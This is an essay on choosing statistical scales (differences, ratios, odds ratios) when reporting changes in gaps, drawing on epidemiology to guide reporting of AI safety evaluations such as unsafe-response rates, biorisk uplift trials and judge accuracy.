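Health researchers have faced this choice when comparing death rates. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares deaths from prostate cancer among Black and white men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference between the two groups' death rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. The rate fell more among Black men in absolute terms (24 per 100,000, compared with 13 among white men) but less in proportional terms (31%, compared with 36%).

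Both calculations are correct, but several studies reported only the ratio and concluded that the inequality had grown. To show the problem with this, Harper and colleagues imagine a treatment that cuts the rates to 2.2 and 1.0 deaths per 100,000. The ratio would be 2.2, slightly higher than in 1990, although hardly anyone would die of the disease. They argue that relying on the ratio alone means valuing equality for its own sake, whatever happens to overall health.

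Obesity among American men is closer to the stressor case, because the rates went up. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the rate rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41, the same pattern as the fictional safety test.

The conflict also appears over longer periods. De Gelder, Menvielle and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term trends of inequalities in mortality in 6 European countries*, analysed 3.9 million deaths between 1970 and 2010. In Turin, annual deaths per 100,000 men aged 35 to 79 changed as follows:

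| Turin | Low education | High education | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 1,730 | 1,322 | 408 | 1.31 |
| 2005–2009 | 826 | 486 | 340 | 1.70 |

De Gelder and colleagues lean towards absolute differences, because the extra deaths affect people's lives more than the relative excess of an increasingly rare event. Mackenbach, one of the co-authors, has also argued on pragmatic grounds that relative inequalities are harder to reduce when everyone's health is improving. In response, *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* reports that relative inequalities in mortality have improved in both Great Britain and the United States.

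The choice of scale can influence decisions as well as descriptions. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale used to report a treatment's effect.

### The scale on which causes add up

Someone trying to understand a stressor wants a scale on which the gap changes only if the stressor does something different to each group. They may not care about harm or fairness.

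Colnet and colleagues use a model based on Russian roulette. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another would die within a year anyway, and that everyone pulls the trigger once on a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. The gun kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the gun | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths with the gun | 25% | 33.3% |
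| Increase | 15 points | 13.3 points |
| Ratio of death rates | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of survival rates | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The gun is equally dangerous to both groups, but only the ratio of survival rates shows this. In this kind of model, Colnet and colleagues prefer the ratio of survival rates for harmful treatments and the ratio of death rates for beneficial ones. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* also favors the ratio of survival rates for harmful treatments.

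The four rates in the fictional example are consistent with two explanations. The stressor may have worked like the gun, in which case it affected group B more, or it may have added a fixed amount to the log-odds, in which case it affected both groups equally.

Berrington de González and Cox object that researchers rarely have the biological knowledge to choose between such stories. Pearce and Greenland add that very different patterns of individual responses can produce the same rates. Their example has two people and two exposures, which we can turn into two prompts, a switch to Hindi and a long document:

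| | Neither | Hindi | Long document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, first prompt | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| System 1, second prompt | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| System 2, first prompt | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| System 2, second prompt | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

Both systems have unsafe-response rates of 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%, so the effects of the two changes on the rates add exactly. In System 2, each prompt is affected by only one of the two changes. In System 1, the second prompt becomes unsafe only when both changes occur together, which is an interaction that can't be seen in the rates.

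An epidemiologist usually can't tell these cases apart, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without each exposure. An AI researcher can run the same prompt in all four conditions, many times if the responses vary. This makes the search for a causal scale more promising in AI safety than in medicine. But the results only show which changes affect the responses to which prompts, and several mechanisms inside the model could produce the same results.

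### Accepting only conclusions about order

The most cautious position is to claim an interaction only when it holds under every monotone transformation. In the fictional example, we can then say that group B is less safe in both conditions and that stress makes both groups less safe, but not that stress affects group B more.

Berrington de González and Cox describe an interaction that meets this standard. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy were 1.54 times as likely to develop endometrial cancer as those who never had. Among obese women, those who had used it were 0.67 times as likely.

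The mortality data include a gap that widened on every scale. Between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, the death rate of Hungarian men with little education rose from 2,033 to 2,624 per 100,000, while the rate for highly educated men fell from 1,769 to 1,020. The new gap contains the old one. (Hungary took the education of the dead from death certificates, and relatives sometimes report it wrongly. But de Gelder and colleagues point out that the type of data didn't change over time, so this is unlikely to explain the trend.)

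Berrington de González and Cox warn that such reversals are relatively rare, and that researchers who accept only reversals could overlook other important interactions. Suppose stress raised group B's rate from 20% to 99%. A safety team would be making a serious mistake if it ignored the interaction because some odd scale might remove it. The best response to this objection is to apply the rule only to claims about a latent quantity, as Wagenmakers and colleagues do, so that the team can still act on the number of unsafe responses.

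### Where a fix would prevent the most harm

Suppose a developer has a fix that halves the unsafe-response rate wherever it is applied, but can apply it to only one group in one condition. Per 1,000 prompts, it would prevent this many unsafe responses:

| | Without stress | With stress |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 200 |
| Group B | 100 | 300 |

The fix does the most good in group B under stress because the rate there is 60%, not because of the gap between the groups. The gap of 200 responses measures only how many unsafe responses the developer would prevent by bringing group B down to group A's rate.

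If the developer halved all four rates, the difference under stress would fall from 20 to 10 points, but the unsafe ratio would stay at 1.5. Someone who looked only at the ratio would see no progress, even though the fix had prevented half of all unsafe responses.

The number of requests from each group can change which group should come first. If 900,000 requests under stress come from group A and 100,000 from group B, the fix prevents 180,000 unsafe responses in group A and 30,000 in group B. Group A should come first whenever it sends more than 1.5 times as many requests as group B, because group B's rate is 1.5 times as high. The unsafe ratio therefore helps set the priority here even for someone who only wants to count harm.

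Stress may be too rare to deserve the most attention. Suppose it affects 5% of group B's requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 190 of the 950 without stress get an unsafe response, as do 30 of the 50 with stress. Halving the unsafe response rate without stress would prevent 95 unsafe responses, while halving it under stress would prevent 15. Both would prevent the same number if stress affected a quarter of requests.

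Severity, like group size, can change which group the developer should fix first. In the example with a million requests, that is group B if its unsafe responses do more than six times as much harm on average as group A's, because 180,000 is six times 30,000. Severity weights are judgements about how bad different harms are, and the developer has to make them whether it uses differences or ratios.

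Group size also affects how researchers measure inequality itself. Harper and colleagues looked at life expectancy in American counties between about 1970 and 2000. A measure that gave every county equal weight rose by 21%, while one that weighted counties by population fell by 10%. With equal weights, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as a resident of Los Angeles County. (The two measures also use different formulas, so the weights may not explain the whole disagreement.)

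De Gelder and colleagues' data show something similar for Finnish men. The simple difference in death rates between the least and most educated groups grew from 639 to 667 per 100,000, but the measure de Gelder and colleagues used, which accounts for the size of each group, fell. Similarly, a safety researcher who averages over languages has to choose whether to weight them equally or by number of users.

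### Predicting the effect on a new group

Another reason to prefer a scale is that an effect measured on it in one population might hold in another. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment for high blood pressure. It reduced the share of patients who had a stroke within five years from 20% to 12% among those at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to 0.9% among those at mild risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but doctors have to treat 13 patients to prevent one stroke in the first group and 167 in the second.

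About half the patients were at moderate risk, and the treatment reduced strokes by 4.5 percentage points overall. In a population where only a tenth are at moderate risk, we would expect a reduction of

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.3 points.

A health service that expected 4.5 points there would be badly wrong, while one that relied on the ratio would be right.

We can try the same thing with the fictional safety test. Suppose a third group, C, has an unsafe-response rate of 5% without stress. The prediction for group C under stress depends on which measure we carry over and from which group:

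| Measure of the stressor's effect | Prediction from group A | Prediction from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 35% | 45% |
| Unsafe ratio | 20% | 15% |
| Safe ratio | 37% | 53% |
| Odds ratio | 24% | 24% |

The odds ratio gives the same prediction from both groups because A and B do not interact on the log-odds scale. That is some reason to try it first, but two groups are weak evidence about a third. A developer with data on 20 languages could run a much better test by predicting each language's result from the others and checking which measure's predictions are closest to the actual results.

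The theoretical evidence seems mixed. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* found the difference to be the least stable measure, partly because it often can't stay constant at all. If we choose three of the four rates at random, there is always a fourth rate that keeps the odds ratio constant. For the unsafe ratio, such a rate exists in three quarters of cases, and for the difference in two thirds. In the remaining cases, the fourth rate would have to be below 0% or above 100%. But this comparison treats all combinations of rates as equally likely, and the paper acknowledges that real rates may not behave that way.

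Surveys of medical research find that effects measured as differences vary significantly between studies more often than effects measured as ratios. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because tests for variation have different power on different scales. If a treatment works in one group and does nothing in another, its effect varies on every scale, but that variation can be easier to detect on one scale than on another.

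Colnet and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the difference is the easiest measure to generalize because researchers need to correct for fewer characteristics when the new population has a different mix of people. They need only the characteristics that change the treatment's effect in percentage points, whereas other measures generally require every characteristic that affects the outcome and differs in frequency between the two populations.

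So the two results are compatible. An uncorrected odds ratio may be more likely to hold in a new population, while a difference may be easier to correct. But that advantage has limits. With yes-or-no outcomes, a 30-point increase is impossible in a group that starts at 80%. And if the effect in points depends on the starting rate, as it did for strokes, researchers have to correct for whatever determines that rate.

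### The ceiling on uplift multiples

An uplift trial tests how much AI helps with a task by comparing people who have access to AI with people who don't. Developers use such trials to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group used only the internet, while another group could also use Claude without its safeguards. Experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4.

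One way to express uplift is as a multiple, which is the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. If scores can't exceed 100%, then

multiple ≤ 1 / control score.

| Control score | Highest possible multiple | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 95 points |
| 25% | 4 | 75 points |
| 50% | 2 | 50 points |
| 90% | 1.1 | 10 points |

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed this problem in the Opus 4 trial. They report that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the control group's score, which was 25%, so the group with AI would have needed 125% to reach it. They note that this could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but that the system card didn't give their range. If 100% was the maximum, the model would have stayed below the threshold even if every participant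 who used it had written a perfect plan.

They also wondered how the system card's "raw uplift" of 0.8 related to the multiple. Their best guess was that Anthropic subtracted the control score from the score with AI and divided the result by the score with AI. This equals 1 − 1 / multiple, which is 0.8 for a multiple of five, so their guess fits. But this measure has the same problem as the multiple, because with a control score of 25% it can't exceed 0.75.

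Health researchers have run into the same limit. *Variations in relative health inequalities* found that the size of relative inequalities depended on how common death or illness was, and suggested this could be partly a mathematical artefact.

A high score in the control group also limits the difference a study can measure. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but the people without Claude did surprisingly well. That left little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude would help with harder work.

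Multiples are especially imprecise in small trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's trial of weapons planning had eight to ten participants per group. Suppose that nine people in a control group average 25%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the true average runs from about 10% to 40%, so the highest possible multiple, which requires a score of 100% in the other group, could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10.

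Anthropic used a different kind of threshold in a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists had to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants with AI averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This threshold avoids the ceiling problem, but it doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because biologists who could do the task unaided would meet it even if the AI gave them no help.

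Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This difference can be expressed as 35% fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview or as 20% more failures avoided. Neither percentage measures how much more likely participants were to succeed, because a protocol fails whether it has four critical failures or seven.

For a decision about misuse, the most relevant quantity is the increase in the number of people who could succeed, weighted by how much damage they could do. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the chance grows tenfold and there are nine more successes per 1,000 attempts, whereas an increase from 20% to 40% only doubles the chance but adds 200 successes. Even nine more would be far too many if the weapon could kill thousands.

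No participant in the virology trial wrote a complete protocol. But only twelve people used Mythos Preview. If each had a 22% chance of success, all twelve would still have failed about one time in twenty.

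## How to report a change in a safety gap

Medical researchers have had written guidance on reporting interactions for more than a decade. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the source of the contraceptive pill example in the first section, has a general 22-item checklist. Knol and VanderWeele (2012) cover interactions specifically in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*. They found that authors often leave out what readers need to judge an interaction on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. They recommend comparing every combination of the two factors with a single reference group, and reporting the interaction on both scales with confidence intervals.

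Few researchers seem to do this. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (2022) reviewed 52 articles on medical trials that tested whether some patients respond differently to a treatment, and 45 of them used only relative measures. Those 45 were more likely than the others to put a misleading spin on their results. They were also more likely to cite CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, so citing a general guideline is not enough.

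A safety researcher could use the following procedure.

1. Before running the test, state the question and choose the main scale. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever scale gives the most striking result. STROBE asks authors to state their hypotheses and the quantities they will estimate, and naming the scale makes this more specific.
2. Publish all four rates with the counts behind them, so that readers can calculate any other measure themselves. This goes slightly further than the table of effects that Knol and VanderWeele ask for.
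3. Give the change in the gap as a difference and on at least one relative scale, with an interval for each. The two can point in opposite directions, and a reader who sees only one won't know. This is Knol and VanderWeele's main recommendation.
4. Say whether the groups change places or the stressor moves them in opposite directions, because only then does the interaction survive every change of scale. This check comes from psychology, and Rohrer and Arslan recommend it too.
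5. Look for rates at or near 0% and 100%, and test the scorer's accuracy in each group. Either problem can create or hide a gap. STROBE asks authors to describe how they measured the outcome in each group, but checking an AI judge against people is an addition for safety tests.
6. Write a conclusion that claims no more than these results support. STROBE considers it insufficient to say only whether a result is significant, but the wording suggested below is new.

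The order of the steps is also new, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### One contrast on three scales

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, followed most of these steps in a study of a benchmark for search models. The benchmark tests whether a model can find an AI-written rewording of a given maths problem. They suspected that a search model could get a high score by learning what such rewordings look like, without getting much better at recognizing equivalent problems.

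They trained two copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples. An AI wrote the first copy's examples using the benchmark's own prompt, while algebra software generated and verified the second copy's. They then tested both copies on the benchmark and on real duplicates, olympiad problems that several countries had printed in different languages. The score is the share of searches in which the right problem came first.

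| Source of training examples | Benchmark | Real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra software | 17.1% | 56.5% |
| Benchmark's own prompt | 62.4% | 66.3% |
| Gap | 45.3 points | 9.7 points |

This comparison has the same structure as a safety gap under stress, with two models as the groups and the switch to real duplicates as the stressor. The gap shrank by 35.6 points. Because the benchmark and real-duplicate scores lie in different parts of the range, Habibullah and colleagues also measured the change in log-odds and in error reduction, the share of the weaker model's mistakes that the stronger one avoids.

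| Scale | Gap on benchmark | Gap on real duplicates | Change (95% interval) | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45.3 | 9.7 | 35.6 (32.6 to 38.3) | 78.5% |
| Log-odds | 2.09 | 0.41 | 1.68 (1.56 to 1.79) | 80.3% |
| Error reduction | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.38) | 60.0% |

The gap shrank on all three scales, but the share of the advantage that did not carry over to real duplicates ranges from 60% to 80%, depending on the scale. Unless the writer names the scale, "most of the advantage disappeared" is therefore a better summary than "four fifths of the advantage disappeared".

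The study gives two intervals for the 35.6 points. The interval in the table covers only variation between training runs. The wider interval, from 29.5 to 41.5, also covers variation from the choice of test problems, so it is the right one for a claim about such problems in general. A report should state which kinds of variation its interval covers.

Habibullah and colleagues also tested the models on real duplicates in a single language. Before seeing those results, they wrote down that success would require the gap to shrink by at least 22.67 points, with an interval that excluded zero. No shrinkage would count as refuting their explanation, and anything in between would count as partial support. The gap shrank by 50.3 points (41.9 to 58.8). They also reported several predictions that failed.

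The main finding was checked on three scales, but it depended more on the choice of cut-off than on the choice of scale. When Habibullah and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right problem was anywhere in the top five, the gap was 7.3 points on the benchmark and 7.5 on the original real duplicates, so it didn't shrink.

### Agreement across scales is not a crossover

Even though the three scales agree, the interaction in this study is removable, so some monotone transformation must make the gap constant. This follows from the rule in the section on removable interactions, because the model trained with the benchmark's prompt scored higher on both tests and both models scored higher on real duplicates than on the benchmark.

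That transformation would have to treat the step from 62.4% to 66.3% as equal to the step from 17.1% to 56.5%. I can't think of a reason why 4 points there should count as much as 39 points lower down, so the conclusion that the gap shrank seems safe. But it rests on a judgement about which scales are plausible, and a report should say so. Agreement between the usual scales is useful evidence, but another scale could still remove the interaction.

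The same study contains a real crossover, which no change of scale can remove. Habibullah and colleagues trained a third model on AI-written rewordings from a prompt unrelated to the benchmark and on wrong answers from the algebra software. The model trained with the benchmark's own prompt beat this third model by 15.5 points (14.1 to 16.7) on the benchmark, but lost to it by 11.8 points (6.1 to 17.3) on real duplicates in different languages.

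To claim a crossover, a researcher needs an interval for each gap, because an interval for the interaction can exclude zero even if the same group is always ahead. On duplicates in a single language, the model trained with the benchmark's prompt was ahead of the third model by 7.1 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 17.0. That interval includes zero, so the data don't show a reversal for these duplicates, though the reversal holds for the other kind of real duplicate.

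### Ratios with small baselines

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tested whether a defence against one risk makes a model worse on another. They compared 32 defended models with the originals on up to six risk scores each. Their main measure is the relative change, the increase in the score divided by the original score. They warn that a small original score can inflate this measure, so they also publish every score before and after the defence.

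One safety score measures how often a model fails to refuse questions containing social stereotypes. A safety defence raised this score from 0.21% to 0.42% in Gemma-2-2B, an increase of 100%. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with one non-refusal before the defence and two after it, out of 475 responses each time. Reporting the counts would make it obvious that this doubling means very little.

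The original score can also change which model seems most affected. Meng and colleagues applied a defence against bias to three models and measured how many requests for private information the models failed to refuse.

| Model | Before and after the defence | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.0% to 19.9% | 14.9 points | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% to 77.7% | 31.5 points | 1.7 | 4.1 |
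| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4% to 26.3% | 23.9 points | 11.1 | 14.8 |

The defence increased non-refusals in the larger Llama model by the most percentage points, but by the least on both relative measures. The main results show only relative changes, which were 68% for this model and "more than 200%" for the other two. Readers would have to look up the scores in an appendix to see that this model had the largest increase in percentage points.

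Meng and colleagues flag a comparison if the original score was at most 5% and changed by less than 5 points. They keep these comparisons in their tables but leave them out of the summary statistics. This seems sensible for most of their tests, but the right thresholds depend on how bad the outcome is. For example, the rule would leave out a rise from 0.1% to 1% in the rate of useful answers about biological weapons, which might be the most important result in a study.

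### Checking for zeros and testing the judge

A comparison with a group that scores almost zero may not be worth interpreting. On the hardest level of the maths benchmark, the model trained on the algebra software's examples ranked the right problem first in only 0.16% of searches. Habibullah and colleagues considered comparisons with it uninformative at that level, so they used their third model, which scored 10.3%, as the reference instead.

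The scorer needs the most attention when unsafe responses are rare. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two AI judges from different companies label responses from 21 open-weight models. The judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless prompts, but differed substantially on how often models responded unsafely to harmful ones. Most of the gaps in earlier sections are based on the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts.

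Al Hasan and Biswas also reported that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. The first rate is five times the second, but a judge that wrongly flagged two in a thousand safe responses could produce the 0.20% rate even if the model never gave an unsafe response. To rule this out, people would have to check the flagged responses in both groups.

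The groups also need a similar mix of prompts. In this study, some groups appeared more often in the harmful prompts, which by itself raises their refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas recalculated each group's rate with a common mix, which changed the rates by up to 2.2 percentage points. A correction of that size matters when the gap between groups is only a few points.

### A model report

A researcher might report the fictional example as follows. Group A is English, group B is Hindi, and the stressor is a long document before the prompt. The intervals come from the section on testing, with 200 prompts per cell.

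| | Without document | With document | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, English | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 points (22 to 38) |
| Unsafe responses, Hindi | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 points (31 to 49) |
| Difference, Hindi minus English | 10 points | 20 points | 10 points (−2 to 22) |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 2.0 | 1.5 | × 0.75 (0.44 to 1.29) |
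| Ratio of safe rates | 0.89 | 0.67 | × 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | × 1.0 (0.50 to 2.02) |

> We tested whether long documents lead to more additional unsafe responses in Hindi than in English. Before running the test, we chose the difference in percentage points as our main measure because our question was about the number of unsafe responses. We divided 800 prompts at random into four sets of 200, translated two sets into Hindi, and put a long document before each prompt in one set per language. Hindi prompts got more unsafe responses than English ones with and without a document, and documents raised the rate in both languages, so a change of scale could remove or reverse the widening of the gap. The gap grew from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the interval for this change runs from −2 to 22 points. The ratio of unsafe rates fell and the odds ratio stayed the same.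 Only the ratio of safe rates changed by more than we would expect by chance, and it was not our main measure. No rate was close to 0% or 100%. Speakers of each language relabelled 100 randomly chosen responses from each set without seeing the AI judge's labels. The judge had caught 46 of 50 unsafe responses in English and 73 of 80 in Hindi, and had wrongly flagged 3 of 150 safe responses in English and 3 of 120 in Hindi. Its accuracy was similar with and without a document. Correcting the rates for these errors would raise the change in the gap from 10 to about 12 points and leave the odds ratio the same in both conditions. Our results suggest that long documents lead to more additional unsafe responses in Hindi than in English, but a larger test would have to confirm this. They do not show that long documents weaken the model's safeguards more in Hindi.

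If each set had 1,000 prompts and the rates stayed the same, the interval for the main measure would exclude zero, and the researchers could state the first conclusion without asking for a larger test. They would still have to keep the last sentence, because a larger sample doesn't show which scale measures the strength of the safeguards.

### Matching the wording to the results

This table gives the strongest statement that each pattern of results supports, assuming the intervals rule out chance and the scorer works equally well in both groups.

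| Pattern | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| Every scale checked shows a wider gap, and the groups keep their order | "The gap widened in percentage points, as a ratio and in odds, although a less common scale could remove the change." |
| The scales disagree | "The gap grew from 10 to 20 percentage points, while the ratio of the unsafe rates fell from 2.0 to 1.5." |
| The groups change places, with a clear gap in each condition | "Group B was less safe without stress and group A was less safe with it, so stress raised group A's rate more on any scale." |
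| Neither group gave an unsafe response to 200 prompts before stress | "Under stress, group B's rate was 20 points higher. Any gap before stress was probably below 1.5 points, but we can't tell whether the ratio between the groups changed." |

These sentences are all about rates. A claim about the strength of the safeguards still needs an argument for the chosen scale, even if every common scale leads to the same conclusion. Rohrer and Arslan recommend spelling out such assumptions and changing them as an ordinary robustness test. If the conclusion changes, researchers should state which assumption it depends on.

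### Would several scales confuse readers?

A reader who wants to know whether the gap widened may not be happy to hear that the answer depends on the measure. That is a good reason to put the main measure first and most of the others in a table, but not to leave any out, because a single number is only clearer if the reader would have drawn the same conclusion from the rest.

Reporting two scales doesn't have to take much space. An example abstract in STROBE, from a Danish study of people with HIV, reports in one sentence that their death rate relative to the general population fell with age while their excess death rate rose. The public can understand two scales too, at least when each has an obvious use. Rohrer and Arslan mention a chart of COVID-19 infections on the website Our World in Data, where viewers can switch between a linear and a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale makes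 it easier to see which countries are slowing the spread, while the linear scale makes it easier to see which will run out of intensive care beds first.

### Do several scales give more chances to find something?

Testing for a change in the gap on several scales is a problem if the researcher is free to report whichever result is significant. This is worse than the usual problem of running many tests, because the gap has to change on some scale whenever the groups differ and the stressor has an effect. A researcher with enough data who tries every scale is therefore certain to find a significant change.

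The usual remedy of requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only delays the problem. In the fictional example with 2,000 prompts per cell, the gap would widen significantly as a difference and narrow significantly as an unsafe ratio, even with a threshold of 5% divided by four. Neither result would be a false alarm, since both changes are real. A better remedy is to choose the main scale in advance and use the others only to describe the result.

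Corrections for multiple comparisons are more useful when a study tests many groups, stressors or outcomes. Meng and colleagues kept 166 comparisons for their summary and found a significant change in 128 of them. At the 5% level, they would expect about eight significant changes if the defences had no side effects, so chance could explain some of their findings but not most. Their test accounts only for random variation in the responses to a fixed set of prompts, so another set might give different results.

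Habibullah and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests either. They report each prediction they had written down in advance as passed or failed. They keep these predictions separate from their other analyses, which include 66 comparisons between models, and say the p-values for those analyses describe the data but don't establish significance.
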